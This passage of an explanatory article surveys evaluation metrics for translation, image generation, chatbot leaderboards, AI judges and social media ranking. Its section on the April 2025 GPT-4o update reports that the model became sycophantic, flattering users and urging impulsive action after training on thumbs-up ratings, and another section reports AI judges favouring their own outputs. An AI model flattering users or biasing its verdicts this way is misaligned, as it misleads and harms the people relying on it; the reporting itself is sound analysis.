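"Allergy" can now get credit for matching "allergic", but negation remains a problem. Suppose that in the dangerous translation, the closest match to "not" has a similarity of 0.5, and the closest matches to the other six reference words have similarities of 0.95. Recall is still (6 × 0.95 + 0.5) / 7 = 0.89. Oliva and colleagues note that sentences with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings.

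A fixed formula can't take into account that "not" matters more than "the". Trained metrics learn such differences from human grades. COMET, the best known, starts from a multilingual language model. Its developers trained it on translations that people had graded from 0 to 100 for WMT, an annual translation competition. It takes the original sentence, the translation and the reference, and predicts the grade on a scale from 0 to 1. A version called CometKiwi doesn't need the reference. MetricX works the same way but uses a larger model. According to Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, its 2025 version is based on Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters. Trained metrics have usually matched human grades better than word counts have, though not in every test.

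### Credit for empty and foreign output

A trained metric can fail on outputs unlike those in its training data. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, gave COMET several kinds of output for a test of translation from English into Russian:

| Output | Average COMET score |
|---|---|
| A real system's Russian translations | 0.853 |
| The same system's Ukrainian translations | 0.797 |
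| The same system's Chinese translations | 0.536 |
| Unrelated but fluent Russian sentences | 0.463 |
| Empty lines | 0.316 |

The Chinese translations convey the meaning, so giving them some credit is defensible, but they are useless to someone who needs Russian. BLEU would score them near 0 and an empty line exactly 0. COMET's training data probably contained no empty lines. Across eight language pairs, COMET scored an empty line higher than the system's translation of the same sentence in 21 of 12,861 cases.

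COMET scores also depend on how the metric is run. An outdated version of the software scored the same German translations at 0.796 instead of 0.837, and the same Chinese ones at 0.911 instead of 0.862. Storing COMET's parameters as 8-bit numbers to save memory raised the average score for German from 0.822 to 0.852, which could look like an improvement. But COMET then agreed with people about which of two systems was better for only 38.5% of pairs, down from 88.5% and worse than guessing.

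Scores aren't comparable between languages either. When Zouhar and colleagues trained COMET without the lowest quarter of grades for German, its average score for a fixed set of German translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790. The metric had partly learned how well systems usually do in German, not only how good a given translation is.

Errors in numbers and names are harder to catch because the output looks normal. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, looked for such errors by using the metric COMET to choose translations. In this method, a system generates many candidate translations, scores each one using the others as references, and picks the one with the best average score. If the metric is insensitive to some kind of error, the chosen translations will contain more of it. They found that COMET was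 not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names, and that extra training on artificial examples didn't fully fix this. A translation that changes a dose from 10 mg to 100 mg could therefore score almost as well as a correct one.

Some of these failures have simple remedies. Zouhar and colleagues recommend setting the score to 0 for empty lines and for output in the wrong language, reporting the software version, and running BLEU or chrF as a check. But Lavie and colleagues report that in 2025, automatic metrics were still vulnerable to fluent text unrelated to the original.

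### From single references to sets of images

Many different pictures could satisfy a request such as "a dog on a beach", so no single picture can serve as the reference. Image researchers therefore mostly compare sets of images. The Inception Score, from 2016, uses Inception, a network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The score is high if Inception gives one class a high probability for each generated image and the images cover many classes. It doesn't compare the generated images with real ones, so a generator that repeatedly produced the same perfect picture of each class would get an excellent score.

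The Fréchet inception distance (FID), from 2017, fixed this by comparing generated images with real ones. A program runs both sets through Inception and records 2,048 numbers per image from the layer before the final classification. It calculates the mean μ of these features in each set and their covariance Σ, a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Then

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

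where r stands for real, g for generated, and Tr for the sum of a table's diagonal entries. Lower is better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and generated images have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5, the distance is 0.25. FID therefore penalises some losses of variety that the Inception Score misses.

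The formula gives the true Fréchet distance between two normal distributions, but the features of real image sets are not normally distributed. Suppose the real feature follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the generated feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The generated feature's mean is (1 − 1)/2 = 0 and its variance is (1² + (−1)²)/2 = 1, so the formula gives 0. Yet 38% of the real values and none of the generated values lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The true squared distance, which is the smallest average squared shift that turns one distribution into the other, is about 0.40.

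In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) used a program to adjust 512 images of random noise until the mean and covariance of their features matched those of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for a fresh set of real photographs. Part of this gap comes from the small sample. Estimating the covariance table's roughly four million entries from 512 images leaves large errors, which inflated the fresh photographs' score. But even in large samples, FID can miss differences that leave the mean and covariance unchanged. With 25,000 images' worth of features in each set, an artificial two-cluster distribution with the right mean and covariance scored 2.00, compared with 1.99 for real features. Chen's experiment shows that a low FID doesn't guarantee good images. It doesn't show that FID usually gets rankings wrong, because ordinary generators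 don't produce such images by accident.

### Where FID and people disagreed

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, tested how FID ranks realistic generators. They collected images from 41 generators trained on four datasets, and more than 1,000 paid participants made 207,000 judgements of whether an image was real or fake. The more often people were wrong about a generator's images, the more realistic those images were.

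By this measure, diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture step by step, were the most realistic on three of the four datasets and tied with other models on the fourth, which consists of faces. FID often ranked them below generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type trained to produce images that a second network misclassifies as real. Stein and colleagues measured variety separately and ruled out the possibility that diffusion models ranked lower because their images were less varied, which FID would penalise and the participants couldn't notice. For example, GigaGAN matched the variety of the training data less closely than most diffusion models did, but had a better FID.

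They attributed the problem largely to Inception, which responds mostly to features that help it sort images into its 1,000 classes. In portraits, the regions that affected FID most were usually outside the face. They therefore proposed keeping the Fréchet formula but replacing Inception with DINOv2, a newer image model trained without labels on a large and varied collection of pictures. The resulting distances agreed much better with the participants' judgments.

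This replacement doesn't detect copying. A generator that reproduced its training images would score extremely well on any distance to them, and none of the automatic tests for copying that Stein and colleagues tried was reliable. They recommend searching directly for near-duplicates of training images.

Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, blamed both the features and the formula. They compared two versions of Muse, which generates images from text in repeated rounds of refinement. One version used all its rounds and the other stopped early. Three raters compared the two images for each of 1,633 prompts:

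| | Full version | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons won with raters | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID (lower is better) | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| CMMD (lower is better) | 0.721 | 0.951 |

Jayasumana and colleagues also damaged the images from the full version of Muse by replacing a random fifth of the codes from which a program reconstructs each picture. The images became visibly worse, but FID improved to 18.02. The researchers already knew that FID gave better scores to early-stopped versions of Muse when they picked this pair, so the result shows that FID can fail badly but is little evidence of how often it does.

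CMMD, their replacement, changes two things. The features come from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with captions, and the distance is the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average k(real, real′) + average k(generated, generated′) − 2 × average k(real, generated)

Here k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²) measures similarity. It is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for distant ones, and σ sets how quickly it falls with distance. If the two sets have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is 0. For the normal distribution and the coin, with σ = 1, the result is about 0.044, so this distance distinguishes them. CMMD also gives stable results with far fewer images than FID, which needed more than 20,000 in one test.

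The features are probably the main cause of the disagreement with people. Jayasumana and colleagues also tried the kernel Inception distance, which applies a version of MMD to Inception's features and doesn't assume normality, but it still gave a better score to the worse version of Muse. In Stein and colleagues' study, Fréchet and kernel distances ranked generators almost identically when they used the same features.

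### What image researchers use now

FID has since become hard to interpret. On ImageNet, researchers usually measure it against the training set. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the real photographs in the separate validation set score 1.68, and many generators now score better than that.

Yang and colleagues proposed a score called FDr6. It divides a generator's Fréchet distance from the training set by that of the validation photographs, and averages this ratio over six sets of features, including those of Inception, DINOv2 and CLIP. Real photographs score 1 by definition, and a score of 2 means that the generated images are on average twice as far from the training set. The change reorders some generators:

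| | FID | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| REPA-E | 1.17 | 3.04 |
| LightningDiT | 1.42 | 4.57 |
| Drift-L (pixel version) | 1.43 | 10.51 |
| VAR-d30 | 1.97 | 6.70 |

Drift-L matches LightningDiT and beats VAR-d30 on FID, but is far behind both on FDr6. People who compared pairs of images preferred real photographs even to images from the best generator in the study. This is evidence that FDr6 is right about the gap between real and generated images, but weaker evidence that it ranks generators correctly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that FDr6 results depend on which six models supply the features, and that the Fréchet formula still assumes that each model's features are normally distributed.

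Some researchers soon adopted the score. *FeaTok* (2026) reports FDr6 in its main text and FID in an appendix, with a warning against reading much into small gains in FID. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) also uses FDr6. For generators trained on one of the six sets of features, the paper also reports the average over the other five.

Other papers report FID alongside additional metrics. *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) and *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) both add a Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features, precision and recall. For images, precision is the share of generated images whose features lie close to those of real images, and recall is the share of real images whose features lie close to those of generated images. A generator that always produces the same realistic image of a golden retriever has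 high precision but almost no recall. *CADMA* (2026) objects that FID and CMMD both combine realism and variety in one number, so readers can't tell which improved. Separate scores are also imperfect, since Stein and colleagues found that precision didn't consistently match human judgments of realism.

Text-to-image generators also need to be tested on whether the picture matches the request, because a realistic picture of a cat is wrong if the user asked for a dog. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) reports FID and CMMD along with two scores for individual images. CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its caption, and ImageReward predicts which pictures people will prefer.

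### Why old metrics persist

One reason is that BLEU and chrF run in moments on any computer, while scoring one German test with COMET took Zouhar and colleagues about two minutes with a graphics card and 38 minutes without one. Word and character counts also need no training data in the language being evaluated. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (de Gibert and de Gibert, 2026) used chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words and word pairs, as its main metric, partly because COMET and MetricX hadn't been tuned on Esperanto. This caution may have been unnecessary, since MetricX had an average rank correlation of 0.33 with human judgements on translations from Spanish into Esperanto, compared with 0.12 for chrF++.

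Ease of computation explains less of FID's continued use. CMMD needs fewer images, and Jayasumana and colleagues calculated its distance for 30,000 images in 0.07 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for the Fréchet distance. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) defends metrics like FID as a reproducible baseline when large human studies are impractical, but CMMD is reproducible too. FID's main advantage is probably its long record. Researchers who report FID can compare a new generator with years of published results without rerunning the older ones, and each paper that reports it gives later researchers more reason to do the same.

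These comparisons are less exact than they look. *TRIG* (2026) cites research showing that FID changes with how a program resizes or compresses images, and that the error from using a limited number of images differs between generators. FID also depends on the strength of guidance, which controls how closely images follow the requested class. *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* tries 51 strengths and reports the best FID for each model. BLEU had a similar problem because programs split text into words in different ways. Translation researchers responded with SacreBLEU, a standard program that prints its settings with each score. To compare image generators, Yang and colleagues generated new images from the published models and scored them all with the same code.

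## Using clicks, votes and AI judges as the metric

Most requests to a chatbot have no reference answer, so developers often measure approval instead. They record which of two answers people prefer, how often users press a thumbs-up button or which posts they click on, or they have a language model judge the answers. These data cost little to collect, and much of the data comes from real users. But people often approve of an answer before checking it, and they don't always endorse their own choices on reflection.

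### Blind votes between two models

LMSYS, a group of university researchers, opened the website Chatbot Arena in 2023. It is now a company called Arena, which reports more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, "tie" or "both are bad". The site then shows the models' names, and votes cast after that don't affect the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The founders' paper, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), explains that they chose pairs because it is hard to make a large crowd follow one grading scale.

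The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, turns these votes into ratings. It gives each language model a rating R and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A program then finds the ratings with the lowest log loss on all the votes. Adding 50 points to every rating would change nothing, so only the gaps have a meaning:

| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
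| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The scale comes from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1 (*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, 2026). A model that leads by 100 points still loses more than a third of its votes. The site first used Elo, the chess system, which gives recent games more weight because players improve or decline. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced the switch to Bradley–Terry, which weights old and new votes equally and so suits models that don't change.

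The formula also predicts results for models that have not been compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. Real preferences can differ from this prediction, because one model may be better at code and another at poems. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 requests from each of several topics, using another language model to pick the winners. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53% of those on film recommendations. These win rates correspond to leads of nearly 600 points and about 20 points. With 30 requests per topic, both figures are rough, but a single rating clearly depends on what visitors ask.

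To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a sample of the same pairs. The students looked up facts and took three to five minutes per pair. Ordinary voters agreed with them 73% to 83% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-3.5 Turbo in 76.3% of cases, and the two students did so in 82.5% and 89.4%. These win rates correspond to leads of about 200, 270 and 370 points on the rating scale. Random mistakes pull every win rate towards 50%, which shrinks the gaps between models but usually doesn't change their order. The order can change if one model's errors are harder to spot than another's, and Chiang and colleagues found that voters did overlook factual errors.

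### Correcting for length and style

Voters may also prefer an answer because it is long or well formatted. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added style to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference

For length, the style difference is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their total length, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as much more different than 520 against 500. The program estimates γ together with the models' strengths, so the strengths roughly reflect how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

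Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249. The largest coefficient for formatting was 0.031, for lists. If LMSYS scaled the differences by their standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than that of an equally strong rival would win 56% of the time. That is worth about 43 rating points. The correction moved some models a long way:

| Model | Rank before | Length corrected | Formatting corrected | Both corrected |
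|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

A buyer who looked only at the original ranking would have thought the first three models about equally good.

Tone also affects votes. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used a language model to classify answers by tone and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the same win rate a model would have with a 100-point lead. Part of this could reflect quality, since better models might write more cheerfully. But when Arena corrected for tone, emojis and formatting together, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

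These corrections can go too far. An answer to a maths problem that explains each step is longer than a bare result and usually better, but the regression can't separate the benefit of the explanation from the effect of length, so it may underrate models that explain things well. LMSYS acknowledged this and proposed randomised trials. A trial could, for example, show some voters a padded answer and others the same answer without the padding.

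A regression also removes only the influences that someone has measured. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into blind comparisons partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term to its regression for each bias. Companies can also test several unreleased versions on the site before choosing which one to release, and no style term corrects for that.

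### Voters become harder to please

A rating shows which model people prefer, but both models may be bad. Votes for "both are bad" seem to fill this gap. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tracked the share of these votes over time, using 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of unchanged models. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair. Among votes for one of the two models, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

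The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023. Chen and colleagues identified voters by network address, which several people can share. They could not see the text of the requests, so they controlled for difficulty with labels that a language model had assigned. Harder requests could still explain part of the rise in harshness, but voters also became harsher on easy English requests and in each of the seven most common languages.

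A company that tracks its share of thumbs-down ratings could therefore conclude that its model had got worse when its users had only seen better ones. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some old, unchanged models in the test and subtracting the change in their ratings. When they estimated the monthly change from other models' pairs, the average rise fell from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month.

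### How AI judges work

Votes take time to collect, and a developer who wants to test a new version every hour can't wait for them. An AI judge can deliver thousands of verdicts in that time. Developers use three main designs:

- In single grading, the judge reads one answer and gives it a score, such as 7 out of 10.
- In paired comparison, it reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one.
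- With a rubric, it checks the answer against a list of criteria. For an explanation of fractions, the list might ask whether the result is right, whether every step is there and whether a ten-year-old could follow it.

According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), AI judges are better at comparing two outputs than at grading one. But comparisons become expensive when there are many models. Ten models form 45 pairs, so each request needs 45 comparisons instead of ten grades, or 90 if the judge sees every pair in both orders. Many developers save money by comparing each model with a single baseline. With a rubric, developers can see what to fix, but somebody has to choose the criteria, and people may revise them once they start grading.

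The wording of the judge's prompt matters in all three designs. Oliva and colleagues report that different prompts can produce different scores for the same quality, and that judges agree more with people when the judges have to give reasons. A team that rewrites its judge's prompt should therefore regrade its old results before comparing them with new ones.

### Agreement with experts

In their 2025 review, Oliva and colleagues found that AI judges often follow human judgement more closely than older metrics do, but the correlations are low to moderate and vary a lot between methods. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, spring 2026) reports a larger test, of 21 language models as judges. Its benchmarks included MT-Bench, which has 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers with experts' preferences, and JudgeBench, whose 350 items test whether a judge can tell which answer is objectively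 correct.

| Judge | Agreement with experts (MT-Bench) | Right verdicts (JudgeBench) | Wins for the favoured position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 80.4% | 62.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 69.2% |

On MT-Bench, the judges agree with the experts at nearly equal rates, about as often as the graduate students in the Arena study agreed with each other. Their scores on JudgeBench differ much more. Llama 3.3 70B predicts experts' preferences almost as well as Claude Opus 4.6 does, but is far worse at recognising the correct answer. A developer who picked a judge by its agreement with preferences could end up rewarding wrong answers.

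Norman and colleagues instead emphasise kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and was only 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench. They argue that the raw percentages overstate how well the judges can discriminate. Chance can't explain the whole difference, because 85% agreement would still give a kappa of 0.70 if judge and experts each chose either side half the time. The percentages exclude pairs that the experts called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them, so the low kappas probably come largely from disagreement about when two answers are equally good.

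High agreement may also come from a shared taste for style. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a 2025 machine learning conference paper, found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well a model behaves as intended.

### Biases of AI judges

The last column of the table shows position bias. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so an unbiased one would choose each position 50% of the time. Qwen 3 8B chose one position 69.2% of the time. Leaving ties aside, swapping the answers changed which one it preferred on at least 38% of pairs. When Norman and colleagues repeated the same comparisons, its verdicts were almost always the same, so a developer who tested the judge only by repeating comparisons would have missed the bias.

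The usual correction is to ask the judge twice, with the answers swapped, and count a win only if both verdicts agree. This removes the advantage of either position, but it doubles the number of judge calls and turns many comparisons into ties. Randomising the order needs only one call per comparison and stops the bias from favouring one model on average, but individual verdicts remain unreliable.

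Studies disagree about length bias. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of at most 0.01 between the difference in length and the verdict for any judge. That is surprisingly low, because longer answers are often more complete and even a fair judge should prefer them somewhat. *Judging the Judges* (2026) points to a possible reason. If a program swaps two answers and tracks only which position won, not which answer is longer, any preference for length cancels out and the correlation is near zero.

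After accounting for this, most of the five judges in *Judging the Judges* preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. The study also used two kinds of test pair to separate length from content. When the shorter answer had lost part of its content, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o also marked down longer answers that contained filler. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that length had a stronger effect than position on judges that assess both images and text.

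Developers can correct for length with a regression like Arena's, as the benchmark AlpacaEval does. As with human votes, the correction can penalise answers that are longer because they are better.

A judge may also favour its own output. *MM-JudgeBias* found that judges tended to give their own answers higher scores. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) warns that such bias is hard to separate from quality, because a strong model's answers may be better. Human verdicts on the same pairs help to separate the two. If a judge picks its own answers 60% of the time and people pick them 55% of the time, only the extra five points suggest bias. In *Judging the Judges*, judges varied in which models they preferred and did not consistently favour their own model family.

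*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends a judge from a different family than the model under test, and gives typical sizes of 5–15% for position bias, 10–20% for length bias and 10–25% for self-preference. It takes these figures from earlier research, and judges differ too much for a team to rely on the ranges. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had almost no position bias. A team is safer measuring the biases of its chosen judge on its own task, with some human verdicts for comparison.

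### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

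OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the causes. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

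Most of the checks before release gave good results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users (thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage) | Users seemed to like the model |
| Conversations between expert testers and the model | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

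OpenAI had to choose whether to trust the good scores or the few testers who were uneasy, mostly about the model's tone. It released the model and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to get. If people tend to approve of flattery, both the training and the trial would favor a flattering model. The trial also did not measure how people would feel about the advice a month later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

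OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to:

- block a release because of bad behaviour, even when user trials look good;
- give more weight to expert testers' impressions;
- let volunteers try some models before release;
- announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for the effect of each change. The thumbs ratings are a likely cause, but outsiders can't tell how much they contributed. It is better established that the checks failed, because the company had a written rule against sycophancy but no test of whether the new model followed it.

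### Clicks and stated preferences

Users' behaviour can be even harder to interpret than a thumbs-up. In June 2026, Arena started ranking agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps, partly by what users do, such as downloading a file or asking for another attempt. One of its scores measured how often a model fixed a mistake after a correction from the user. A model that made 20 mistakes and fixed 18 would score 90%, while one that made two and fixed one would score 50%. In September, Arena changed the score to cover every turn it could judge, so getting things right the first time also counts.

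Social media companies rank posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and viewing time. They treat engagement as a revealed preference, which is what people's actions suggest they want. A stated preference is what people say they want when asked. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) compared the two on Twitter (now X) in February 2023.

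They recruited 806 users in the United States. For each one, a program collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, and said for each whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the newest tweets, in standard deviations:

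| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of their own political out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with this algorithm than when they see the newest tweets first. But judged by users' stated preferences, the algorithm is barely better overall and worse for political tweets.

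Later research suggests why engagement can mislead. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values of 715 American users with those expressed in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to share their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, but the values the algorithm amplified correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

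The posts that people liked or shared mostly matched their values. The posts they replied to matched much less, perhaps because people reply to argue. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so an angry reply could bring the user more posts of the same kind. The data on individual behaviour covered only 961 actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say that experiments still have to test this explanation.

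### Whether to rank by what people say they want

Supporters of stated preferences argue that many clicks are impulsive, so an algorithm that learns from them can exploit habits and outrage. Asking people what they want gives them a chance to think about it. Milli and colleagues tried using stated preferences to re-rank the roughly 20 tweets each participant had rated, keeping the ten that person most wanted. Compared with Twitter's selection, the new one was less angry, partisan and hostile, and it made readers happier.

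However, it achieved this almost entirely by removing tweets from the reader's political opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Ranking by stated preference could therefore show people more of what they already believe. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without this shift towards the reader's own side. That version relies on someone's judgement that hostility is bad, as well as on what users want.

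The experiment had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. A larger pool might contain polite tweets from opponents that people would like to see. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more than surveys. People may give answers that make them look good, or say they want serious news and then ignore it. Someone quickly rating a tweet isn't reflecting deeply either, especially after rating 19 others. Surveys are also rare compared with clicks, so a platform would have to predict most people's answers, whereas Milli and colleagues used actual answers.

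Companies funded by advertising have another reason to prefer engagement, because they earn more when people stay longer. But the two goals may conflict less than this suggests. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention. They also cite an experiment on X in which showing hostile posts lower in the feed did not reduce how often people liked or shared content.

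## Testing a new metric against human judgement

A developer who builds a new metric, such as an AI judge with its own rubric, has to show that its scores follow what people think of the same outputs. Researchers call this meta-evaluation. Machine translation is a good field in which to study it, because WMT, the annual translation competition, also holds a contest between metrics. The procedure has six steps:

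1. Collect translations of the same texts from many systems.
2. Have people rate them.
3. Score the same translations with each metric, before its developers can see the ratings.
4. Measure how well each metric's scores agree with the ratings.
5. Test whether the differences between metrics could be due to chance.
6. Try the metrics on hard cases that expose particular weaknesses.

In 2025, Lavie and colleagues compared 48 metrics in this way on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for most pairs. The results of such a comparison depend heavily on the fourth step, because there are several ways to measure agreement.

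### Agreement about whole systems

To find out whether a metric can pick the better of two systems, researchers average the human ratings and the metric's scores for each system and compare the two lists. The traditional measure is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the metric's scores rise in a straight line with the ratings and −1 if they fall in a straight line. A single unusual system can dominate it:

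| System | Average human rating | Average metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 83 | 80 |
| B | 82 | 81 |
| C | 81 | 82 |
| D | 80 | 83 |
| E | 40 | 40 |

The correlation is 0.99, although the metric ranks the four good systems in exactly the wrong order. Without system E, the correlation would be −1. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) cites 2020 work by Mathur and colleagues on this sensitivity to outliers. The sensitivity matters because developers need a metric to choose between good systems and rarely need help recognising a terrible one.

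Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order. The five systems form ten pairs, and the metric correctly orders only the four that include E, so its accuracy is 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

This measure has a weakness too. It treats every pair alike, even if the raters' preference for A over B is so slight that another sample of texts could reverse it. Soft pairwise accuracy, which *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) describes as an extension of pairwise accuracy, takes this uncertainty into account. For each pair, a statistical test on the human ratings gives a number between 0 and 1 that works roughly like a confidence that the first system is better. The same test on the metric's scores gives a second number. The pair then earns

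1 − |human confidence − metric confidence|

and the final score is the average over all pairs. If the raters are 52% confident in A and the metric is 48% confident, the pair earns 0.96, whereas ordinary pairwise accuracy would give it 0. If the raters are 95% confident and the metric is only 60% confident, the pair earns 0.65 instead of 1.

Soft pairwise accuracy makes a metric look better than it is. A useless metric that assigned 50% confidence to every pair would score 0.5 if the raters were certain about every pair, but 0.75 if their confidence were spread evenly between 0 and 1. A score of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean that the metric ordered 85% of the pairs correctly.

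### Agreement about single translations

Some users need a metric that works on single outputs, for example to decide which translations a person should check. *Training and Meta-Evaluating Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics at the Paragraph Level* (2023) describes the usual way to test such a metric, which is to take all the translations of each source text, calculate the share of pairs that the metric orders correctly, and average this share over the texts. Comparing only translations of the same text prevents a metric from raising its score by detecting that some texts are harder to translate than others.

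Ties rarely occur between system averages, but they are common between single translations, especially when both are perfect. Suppose raters give both translations the same score in four of ten pairs. A metric that produces long decimals never gives a tie, so it gets all four wrong. If it orders five of the other six pairs correctly, its accuracy is 50%.

WMT's organisers correct for this by treating small differences in a metric's scores as ties, with the cut-off for each metric chosen to maximise its accuracy. In the example, a cut-off might produce ties on three of the four pairs that raters tied, but also on one pair that the metric had ordered correctly. Accuracy would rise to 70%. This is fairer to metrics with fine scales, but if raters tie on most pairs, a metric can score well with a cut-off that makes nearly every pair a tie.

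*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* proposes a different measure, pairwise difference Pearson (PDP). For each pair of translations of the same text, it takes the difference in human ratings and the difference in metric scores, then correlates the two across pairs. Large differences count for more. Suppose a metric scores a translation that raters gave 88 slightly above one they gave 90, but scores a translation rated 90 far above one rated 40. Its accuracy on the two pairs is 50%, while its PDP is close to 1. Most users would care far more about the second pair. But because PDP is a Pearson correlation, a few disastrous translations can have a large effect on it.

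### Why the two levels can disagree

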